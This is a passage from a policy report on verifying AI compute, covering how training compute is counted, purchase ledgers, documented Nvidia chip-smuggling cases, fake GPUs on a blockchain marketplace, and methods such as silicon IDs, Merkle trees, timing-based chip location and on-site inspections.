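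A purchase record is better at showing what a company can't have done. Suppose a small firm has only ever bought or rented 1,000 H100s. If the chips ran for a year at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which no real training run achieves, they would do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators could conclude without an inspection that the firm had not trained a model above the American threshold that year. Erben and colleagues likewise note that cloud companies' data gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run. They also warn that a developer could escape notice by splitting a run between several cloud companies. A ledger would make that harder, because it would add up all the developer's contracts.

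### Chips that stay inside a company

A company makes no purchase when it uses its own chips, so the ledger could miss large amounts of computing. If Google moved a million H100-equivalents from its advertising business to Google DeepMind, those chips could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 30 times the American threshold. Erben and colleagues likewise expect cloud data to be less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are closely linked or part of the same company.

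The law could require Google to record internal transfers as if they were sales. In a normal sale, the buyer and seller have opposing interests, so each has some reason to object if the other reports it wrongly. Google would be the only party to an internal transfer, so inspectors would have to check the entry as a company's own report on how it uses its chips.

A single developer also uses compute for many purposes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the main stages of training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and running coding and research agents for the company's own staff. A shift in compute from customers to internal agents could be a sign that AI was doing more of the company's research, even though the developer's cloud bill might stay the same. Companies probably track these uses closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, but outside estimates based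 on spending can't separate them in detail.

### What to count towards a model

Even someone with a developer's complete usage logs would have to decide which work to count towards a particular model. The main proposals disagree. Consider an invented project whose final training run takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Work, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Amount | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
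|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 | Count | Count | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 1 | Count | Leave out | Count in one of two estimates |
| Abandoned versions of the model | 2 | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a "teacher" model | 3 | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Tests done only to find dangers | 0.5 | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Total | 13.5 | 13 | 7 | 7.5 |

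By the broadest count, this model is well above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. By the other two, it is below.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, sets the narrowest rules for counting training compute in its *Issue Brief*. The Forum treats training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, so it leaves out work that doesn't make the final model more capable. Developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Forum excludes these repeated operations, along with any versions of the model that the developer abandoned. Companies can calculate the total either from the model's design or from chip-days and peak speed, and can use approximations that change it by less than 5 per cent.

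Casper and colleagues object that narrow rules are easy to exploit. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. If the teacher's training doesn't count, an expensive project can look cheap. They say this happened with DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. So the first of their seven principles is to count everything the developer spends to produce the final system, including on abandoned versions.

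Under two of their principles, developers may leave out the compute behind open models and data that they got for free, and compute used only for work to reduce risks to society. Regulators might still count the compute behind a free resource if the same developer had released it within the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the compute that went into it.

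Developers could also use reasonable estimates, but would have to explain them in an auditable, itemised report. Regulators would update the rules regularly and set separate thresholds for compute and cost. Separate thresholds matter because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written data, which uses no compute, with cheaper model-generated data, which may use a lot. Purchase records also show cost better than they show compute. A developer that pays to query another company's model has an invoice for the cost but may not know how much compute the answers took.

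Erben and colleagues take a position between the other two. They count any computation that directly updates the final model or produces training material tied to that model's current state. This includes running a teacher model to guide the new one, but not training the teacher. They exclude abandoned versions because they see those experiments as contributing to the field as a whole. Unlike Casper's team, they would not exempt safety training, since it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

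They also want developers to estimate the total in two ways. One uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time. The other uses the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Across 23 models, the hardware and design estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben's team would use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which for the invented project is √(8 × 7) ≈ 7.5. Developers would not have to track smaller items in detail if those items together came to less than 20 per cent of the total.

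The narrow rules are reasonable for predicting what a finished model can do, because abandoned versions add little to that model. They work less well once a company has a reason to stay under a limit. The broad count is also closest to what a purchase ledger could check, since the company has to buy or rent chips for abandoned versions and teacher models too. A ledger would not show which of the company's models the chips were used for.

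### Comparing declared uses with the total

Scher and Thiergart would look for a hidden training run by checking how many chip-hours a data centre's declared jobs leave unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose a similar check, which compares the sources of compute with its uses to see whether declared jobs account for nearly all of it. A purchase ledger would help with the sources. For the uses, inspectors would convert each job they had confirmed into chip-hours:

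chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The difficult part is choosing the utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Both declare a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 40 million chip-hours of serving customers, and inspectors confirm both jobs. One company is honest and trains at 40 per cent utilisation. The other trains at 45 per cent and uses the time it saves for a secret run:

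| Millions of chip-hours | Honest company | Cheating company |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 173.6 | 154.3 |
| Serving customers | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Secret training run | 0 | 19.3 |
| Idle | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 216.0 | 216.0 |

If inspectors assume 40 per cent utilisation, both companies' accounts nearly balance, and the inspectors miss a secret run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they assume 45 per cent, they find 21.7 million unexplained chip-hours at both companies, and the honest company can't account for them. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation, and suggest giving honest companies technical help to reach it. Inspectors could also estimate operations from the chips' power use, or check whether its pattern fits the declared job. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that this kind of comparison could reveal undeclared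 training on a single GPU.

The accuracy inspectors need depends on the size of run they want to rule out. At 45 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 62 million chip-hours, or 29 per cent of the total at either company, so inspectors could detect it from fairly rough accounts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.2 million chip-hours, which is less than 3 per cent of that total and would be 0.3 per cent at a company with a million chips. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because sampling may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise.

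A company could also combine a small gap in its chip stock with a small gap in its declared uses. The 1,500 chips missing from the earlier balance would supply 3.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, about half of what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires. The other half could come from unexplained chip time at declared sites. Inspectors who judged each gap separately might dismiss both, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each check than for the two together.

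If a rule limited how much compute a company or country could own, inspectors would not need to know how it was used. They would only have to check the declared chips and make sure there were no large hidden clusters. A purchase ledger would therefore suit a limit on ownership much better than a limit on training.

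## Cases in which records and real chips differed

A Bitcoin entry is itself the payment, so even when an attacker robbed Binance, the coins moved as recorded. An entry in a compute ledger would only describe an event that happened elsewhere, so it could be false.

Putting the ledger on a blockchain wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a distributor records the sale of 8,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company but sends them to someone else. The network's computers can check that both companies signed the entry. If every chip has a serial number, they can also check that the distributor was the last recorded owner, which stops it from selling the same chips twice on the ledger. But they can't check where the chips were delivered, so the false entry passes every test and goes into a block, where it is as hard to alter as a true one. If investigators discover the lie, they can add a correction,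 but the original entry stays.

A permanent false entry has some value as evidence because the people who signed it can't quietly rewrite it once an investigation starts. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya makes a similar case for publishing a fingerprint of TSMC's list of chip identifiers. If an employee working for smugglers deleted chips from the company's database, the fingerprint would expose the deletion, but it would not show where any chip went or whether the list was accurate to begin with.

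### Chips exported under false papers

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, describes a case in which shipping papers misdescribed both the goods and the recipients. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations in violation of US export law, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

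How many of these chips reached China is less clear. At the $28,200 that Epoch AI assumes for an average Hopper chip in 2024, $160 million would buy about 5,700. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates total chip smuggling into China, counts only 1,776 from this case, based on the plea deal.

Prosecutors also charged two other men in connection with the scheme, alleging that the network bought chips through intermediaries who falsely claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in countries that don't require an export licence. The export papers allegedly described the chips as ordinary computer parts. When the department published its account, no court had ruled on these charges.

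The department doesn't explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. American authorities have ways to detect smuggling without relying on paperwork. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries a Reuters report that the authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments.

On a public ledger, the first sales in this case would probably have looked like normal purchases by American customers. A reporter might have wondered why a company without a large data centre was buying thousands of chips. But prosecutors allege that the network used several buyers, which would have made the purchases harder to connect.

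A public ledger would have been more useful in the much larger Supermicro case. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a company that passed them on to China. The sales were real, but the company was allegedly not the final user. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, it had no capacity to store or use so many servers. The indictment describes $510 million worth reaching China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest went there too.

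Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. Running them all would take roughly 118 megawatts at the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave's fleet needed in 2024, and the newer chips among them need more. Data centres of that size are visible in satellite images. If a ledger had shown one company buying 80,000 chips, anyone could have asked which buildings they were in.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

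Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed's servers at several sites and found the equivalent of some 86,000. If Megaspeed started with no chips and neither sold nor scrapped any, the stock equation gives

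0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted-for chips

The gap of 50,000 chips is 37 per cent of everything the company imported, far too large to be a sampling error. But the calculation holds only if Nvidia catalogued every site and no chips were in storage or on their way to a customer. The American authorities are investigating the company. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

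Bloomberg took the first number from import records and the second from Nvidia's checks. A purchase ledger would have made the first number public as the deliveries took place, so outsiders could have asked about the missing chips much earlier. Someone would still have had to visit the data centres and count the chips to get the second. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia will soon require cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool.

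### Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre

In November 2026, Bloomberg found evidence that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Selling these chips to China has always required an American licence. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) explains how the reporters traced one of the machines. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of the most powerful Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The loan documents gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack.

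Gigabyte declined to say who first bought the rack, and nobody has established how it reached China. The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed one server with Blackwell chips and 32 with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shuoyao described its relationship with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

The loan documents were probably more reliable than a shipping declaration, because a lender wants to know that the equipment securing its loan exists. But they became available only after the rack had arrived, and they don't identify the companies that handled it along the way. A purchase ledger with serial numbers would have listed the first buyer and every later owner who recorded a sale. Investigators could then have started by questioning the last owner listed. The ledger alone could not have shown that the rack was in Shanghai, because whoever shipped it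 there illegally was unlikely to record the delivery.

A regulator could get much of this benefit without making the records public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the US Commerce Department require companies to notify it when they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. The department could then have looked up the Shanghai rack in its own records, if the earlier owners had followed the rule.

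Public purchase records can expose restricted chips after they arrive. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or around $30,000 a chip, which is close to the normal price. The chips were part of much larger equipment contracts, so a search of contract titles alone could have missed them. The number found is tiny compared with the estimated hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled.

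Official trade statistics can also reveal a problem when two countries report the same trade separately, as Juniewicz showed with Malaysia's server exports to China. If the importer and exporter had jointly signed one ledger entry, there would have been no second figure to compare.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Purchase records can mislead about where chips went even when nobody has lied. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025 broke down revenue by customers' billing address. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent, or $23.7 billion, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. Products worth at least $21 billion therefore went to other countries. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

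Anyone who used the billing figures to locate the chips would have placed about nine-tenths of this hardware in the wrong country. The difference doesn't rule out smuggling, but it doesn't show it either, because a company with offices in Singapore and data centres in the United States would produce the same figures.

We know about the discrepancy because Nvidia disclosed it. A purchase ledger with separate fields for the billing address, the delivery address and the buyer's parent company would have shown it for every sale, and honest companies could easily fill in those fields. Nvidia's latest accounts divide revenue by customers' headquarters, which gives more information about who is buying but doesn't show where the chips are.

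### How many chips smugglers took to China

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) treats the diversion of AI chips to China as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. Tavenner quotes a figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming the source, which is most likely Epoch AI. Epoch AI's median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the median of an earlier CNAS estimate, for 2024 alone, as about 140,000 chips.

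Epoch AI compares the three estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS's figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, total | No estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
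| H100-equivalents, total | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of its interval, China would have got most of its compute from smugglers. The yearly medians don't add up to the totals because the estimates have long upper tails.

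Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and combines the results. One starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public:

total smuggled = compute in public cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The public smuggling cases add up to some 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed. If three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's missing compute and everything from the smaller cases reached China, the total is 191,000. Epoch AI's central assumption that reports are 80 per cent accurate reduces this to 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total rises to about 610,000. It is 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and almost the same range.

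Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent partly because studies put the detection rate at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Chip smuggling could be easier or harder to detect than either.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

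The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 figure as half of its own calculation. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges.

A purchase ledger would not count smuggled chips directly, since most of them probably began with a genuine sale. But inspectors could use it to measure how many chips are missing, instead of relying on a guess about detection. Suppose they picked 2,000 serial numbers at random from the ledger, and the recorded owners could not produce 60 of the chips. The share of missing chips would be 3 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points. The top of that range is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with more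 than five times for Epoch AI's estimate. Inspectors would need access to data centres in many countries, and some missing chips might have gone somewhere other than China.

### Fake GPUs on a blockchain marketplace

Smugglers have reason to hide chips, but a ledger that rewarded people for listing chips would attract entries for nonexistent ones. This happened at io.net, a marketplace that rents out other people's GPUs and uses the Solana blockchain. Such marketplaces are the closest thing to a real test of a public compute ledger. Solana can verify that io.net paid someone in tokens, but not that the person owns a GPU.

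In early 2024, io.net was offering future rewards to people who connected their GPUs. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that some users responded by making computers imitate GPUs they didn't have. The chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect at one point. The company spent several days separating them from real ones, and some genuine suppliers dropped off the network in the process.

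Outside critics, most prominently the investor Martin Shkreli, also pointed out that io.net's own figures for available GPUs didn't agree with one another. Because these figures were public, the company had to answer questions about them within days. Reporters took much longer to assemble the figures for Megaspeed.

In its defence, io.net said it was still supplying tens of thousands of compute hours a month. If these were GPU-hours, even 90,000 a month would keep only 125 GPUs busy, since a single GPU running all month supplies 720. The company later planned stricter hardware tests, deposits that suppliers would lose if they cheated, and hourly publication of hardware data, with rewards for anyone who spotted fraud.

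The old registrations still distort io.net's public figures. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, found 327,000 registered devices, including fake ones from 2024 and others that had since left. On a typical day only 2,000 to 7,000 (0.6 to 2 per cent) were active, depending on the measure. Some of the difference is normal, because any rental market has more equipment on offer than in use. But no independent body checks how much of the listed capacity is real.

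Customer payments are better evidence of working hardware than registrations, but on several of these networks those payments are small compared with the rewards. Chutes, the leading service on the Bittensor network, pays its computing providers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. Wu sees this as an early-stage subsidy like those Amazon and other cloud companies used.

Some of the computing on Bittensor is real. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators used the network to train a language model with 72 billion parameters, which matched commercially deployed open models on standard tests. Bittensor's network-wide revenue was $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, while CoreWeave, whose contracts are private, averaged about $1.3 billion a quarter in 2025.

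## Methods for verifying ledger entries

A ledger entry might record that a distributor sold 8,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company. The entry is true only if the chips exist, the distributor handed them over, and they are in the buyer's data centre. A fuller record might also state how much computing the chips do. Each fact needs its own check. Some checks work today, and others exist only as designs.

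### Identifiers burned into the silicon

A factory can give every chip a number that is very hard to change. Under an industry standard from 2013, the manufacturer writes an Electronic Chip ID into each die, the piece of silicon inside a chip's package, by blowing microscopic fuses during wafer testing. The ID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Blown fuses cannot be restored. A smuggler could garble the number by blowing more of them, but writing a chosen number would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. nacicankaya, who wants to use these IDs to track AI chips, notes that an inspector can read one with a standard adapter connected to test pins on the circuit board.

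The proposal assumes TSMC keeps a list of the IDs of all the chips it has made. It probably does, since a factory needs IDs to trace faults, but nacicankaya cites no confirmation from TSMC.

A list of dies would still not be a list of AI chips, because some dies fail their tests and each Blackwell package contains two. The packaging plant and the server maker would have to record which dies went into which product. The serial number in the Shanghai loan documents, for example, belonged to a rack of 72 chips.

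### A Merkle tree with four chips

TSMC could protect its list against later changes without publishing it. nacicankaya suggests a Merkle tree, which reduces a list of any length to a single fingerprint, called the root. Suppose the list has four chips, numbered 1041 to 1044. A computer runs each number through a hash function, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one is left:

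| Level | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Chips | A = hash(1041), B = hash(1042), C = hash(1043), D = hash(1044) |
| Pairs | AB = hash(A, B), CD = hash(C, D) |
| Root | hash(AB, CD) |

TSMC publishes only the root. If someone later deletes chip 1043, the hash CD changes, and the root no longer matches the published one. Nobody can hide the deletion by changing other entries, because there is no practical way to find a different list with the same root.

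TSMC could also prove that chip 1043 was on the list without showing the rest of it. It would give an inspector two fingerprints, D and AB. The inspector hashes 1043 to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, and hashes AB with CD to get the root. Each extra fingerprint doubles the length of the list a proof can cover, so a list of 16 million chips needs only 24. However, chip numbers follow a pattern, so the inspector could guess that the next chip is 1044 and check the guess against D. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random value to each number before hashing it.

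Merkle trees already work at this scale. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has used them to record more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

The root protects the list from later changes, but it can't show that the list was complete or where the chips went. nacicankaya finds it far-fetched that TSMC's original list could be false, because the company would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. This argument is good for chips made in 2023 but weaker for chips made after a treaty gives some government a reason to ask for unlisted ones. For future production, inspectors would want a second source, such as the amount of high-bandwidth memory that went into AI chips. TSMC's list also leaves out chips from other factories, including those in China.

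This is still a proposal, but publishing the root would cost almost nothing. Neither the United States nor China controls TSMC, so each might accept TSMC's list more readily than one from the other country.

### Matching reports and signed handovers

A regulator can check a sale by asking the seller and the buyer to report the chips' serial numbers separately. If a distributor reports shipping 8,000 chips and a cloud company reports receiving 6,500, the regulator can compare the two lists to find which 1,500 chips to ask about.

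Matching two parties' reports works best when they have different reasons to tell the truth. The Malaysian and Chinese trade records that Juniewicz compared differ by $3.2 billion. Smugglers in Malaysia had good reason to hide where the servers were going, since the shipments could break American export rules, while importers in China probably had less reason to hide the servers' origin from Chinese customs. Matching won't catch false reports if the buyer is a shell company working with the seller, because their reports will agree.

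A regulator also has to stop one party from copying the other's report. Each party could first submit a fingerprint of its report and reveal the report only after both fingerprints were in. CNAS thinks the US Commerce Department already has the legal authority to require reports through the notification rule CNAS proposed.

Signed handovers would create a continuous history for each chip. nacicankaya describes a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it passes the chip on. TSMC would sign when it delivered the chip to the packaging plant, and the plant would sign when it delivered the chip to the server maker. An inspector who later found the chip in Shanghai could tell from the last signature whom to question.

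A distributor could still sign for a false handover, because a signature doesn't prove that the chips moved. Companies would also be tempted to save work by signing for whole servers without reading the IDs of the chips inside. Someone could then swap the chips without breaking the chain of signed handovers.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place, can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. It sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

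greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is within 200 km, an area that includes southern Malaysia but no part of China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Relaying the message through a computer in Malaysia wouldn't help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to reach Shanghai and return.

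A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion or the chip's owner may have delayed it. Owners can only make a chip look further away than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that manipulated timings would therefore leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. With several landmark servers, unmanipulated replies narrow the range to the area within reach of every server.

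*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It needs a few dozen landmark servers and new software for the chips, but no new chip hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

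CSET's October 2026 study compared timing with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, said in an interview with Tavenner that the study covered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timing. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

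The CSET team then compared the costs of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This result is strong for a simulation because it holds across a very wide range of assumptions, but it is not evidence from real smuggling. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says it is unknowable how much smuggling they would deter.

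CSET also found serious limits. Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, a timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the estimate by that much. Regulators could tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting it over the internet would go unnoticed.

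Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the private key the main security problem for remote location checks, since the landmark server recognises a chip only by its signature. A smuggler who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer the server promptly while the chip was used in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of the GPUs in small tests. A working system would have to distinguish millions of GPUs, so it would be more likely to encounter two with similar fingerprints.

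### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The tool uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. It gave no start date.

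Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 and a smaller share of the total shipped to date. It relies on signed reports from the chips, known as attestation. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100s and H200s in the Hao Global smuggling case, which belong to the older Hopper generation.

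A smuggler will not run a location-checking tool, so regulators would learn most from the chips that don't respond. To notice those, they need a list of the chips that should respond, which is why IAPS recommends combining location checks with a chip registry. Suppose a purchase ledger shows that overseas neoclouds own a million chips, and 970,000 of them respond. Regulators would then know that 30,000 had not responded and may be in storage, broken or in China.

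Fleet Intelligence applies to one group of Nvidia's customers, but the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips generally. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. He acknowledged that they never put this in writing. Nvidia's own announcement is better evidence that location checks are feasible, since a company is unlikely to impose a tool on its customers that doesn't work at all.

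### Counting chips in the building

Inspectors can visit a data centre and look for the listed chips, but they only need to check a sample. The arithmetic is the same as for customers checking a proof of reserves, except that inspectors can choose their sample at random.

Suppose the ledger lists 10,000 chips at a site and 1 per cent of them are missing. The chance that *n* checks find nothing wrong is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, that must be no more than 0.05:

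*n* = log(0.05) ÷ log(0.99) ≈ 299

So checking about 300 chips is enough.

The number rises steeply as the gap gets smaller:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 500 | About 60 |
| 100 | About 300 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The last two rows allow for the fact that inspectors never check the same chip twice, which makes little difference to the others.

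The number of checks needed hardly changes with the size of the list if the missing share stays the same. With a million chips listed and 1 per cent missing, 300 checks are still enough, but that 1 per cent is 10,000 chips. To detect 100 missing chips among a million, inspectors would have to check about 29,500.

Honest companies also have chips that are away for repair. If half a per cent of a company's chips are out of the building for ordinary reasons, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A missing chip would be weak evidence of a false entry until inspectors had followed up the case.

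Choosing a random sample of chips is easier than checking it. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so a site with 10,000 chips would have 1,250 servers. A random sample of 300 chips would be spread over about 270 of them, more than a fifth of the total. Inspectors should not reveal the chosen serial numbers in advance, and they would have to visit all of a company's sites at the same time, because otherwise the company could truck the same chips from one site to the next.

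Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also install security cameras to detect whether chips are removed between visits. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but expensive, and video checks easier to fake. For example, a company could film the same rack twice with different labels.

Checking a sample of ledger entries cannot reveal chips that were never entered. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that tracking new chips is feasible and that finding hidden existing ones is the weak point. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in 29 days. Millions of chips have already been sold, so a ledger started today would depend on their owners to declare them.

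### Metering chips from the inside

A meter inside a chip could record how many operations the chip performs. This count would replace the assumed utilisation that makes declared uses hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, describes three designs.

The cheapest method uses performance counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100. They count floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. They might be good enough for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate.

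Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computing that shrinks as the chip works, and shuts down part of the chip when the allowance runs out. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block and 10,000 blocks, they would take up at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt it with voltage spikes.

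The most secure design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can wipe its keys or disable the chip if someone breaks the seal. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single flaw would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

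A meter can be useful even if it is possible to tamper with it, because even a government with a specialised laboratory would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari wants tampering to leave marks that inspectors can find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

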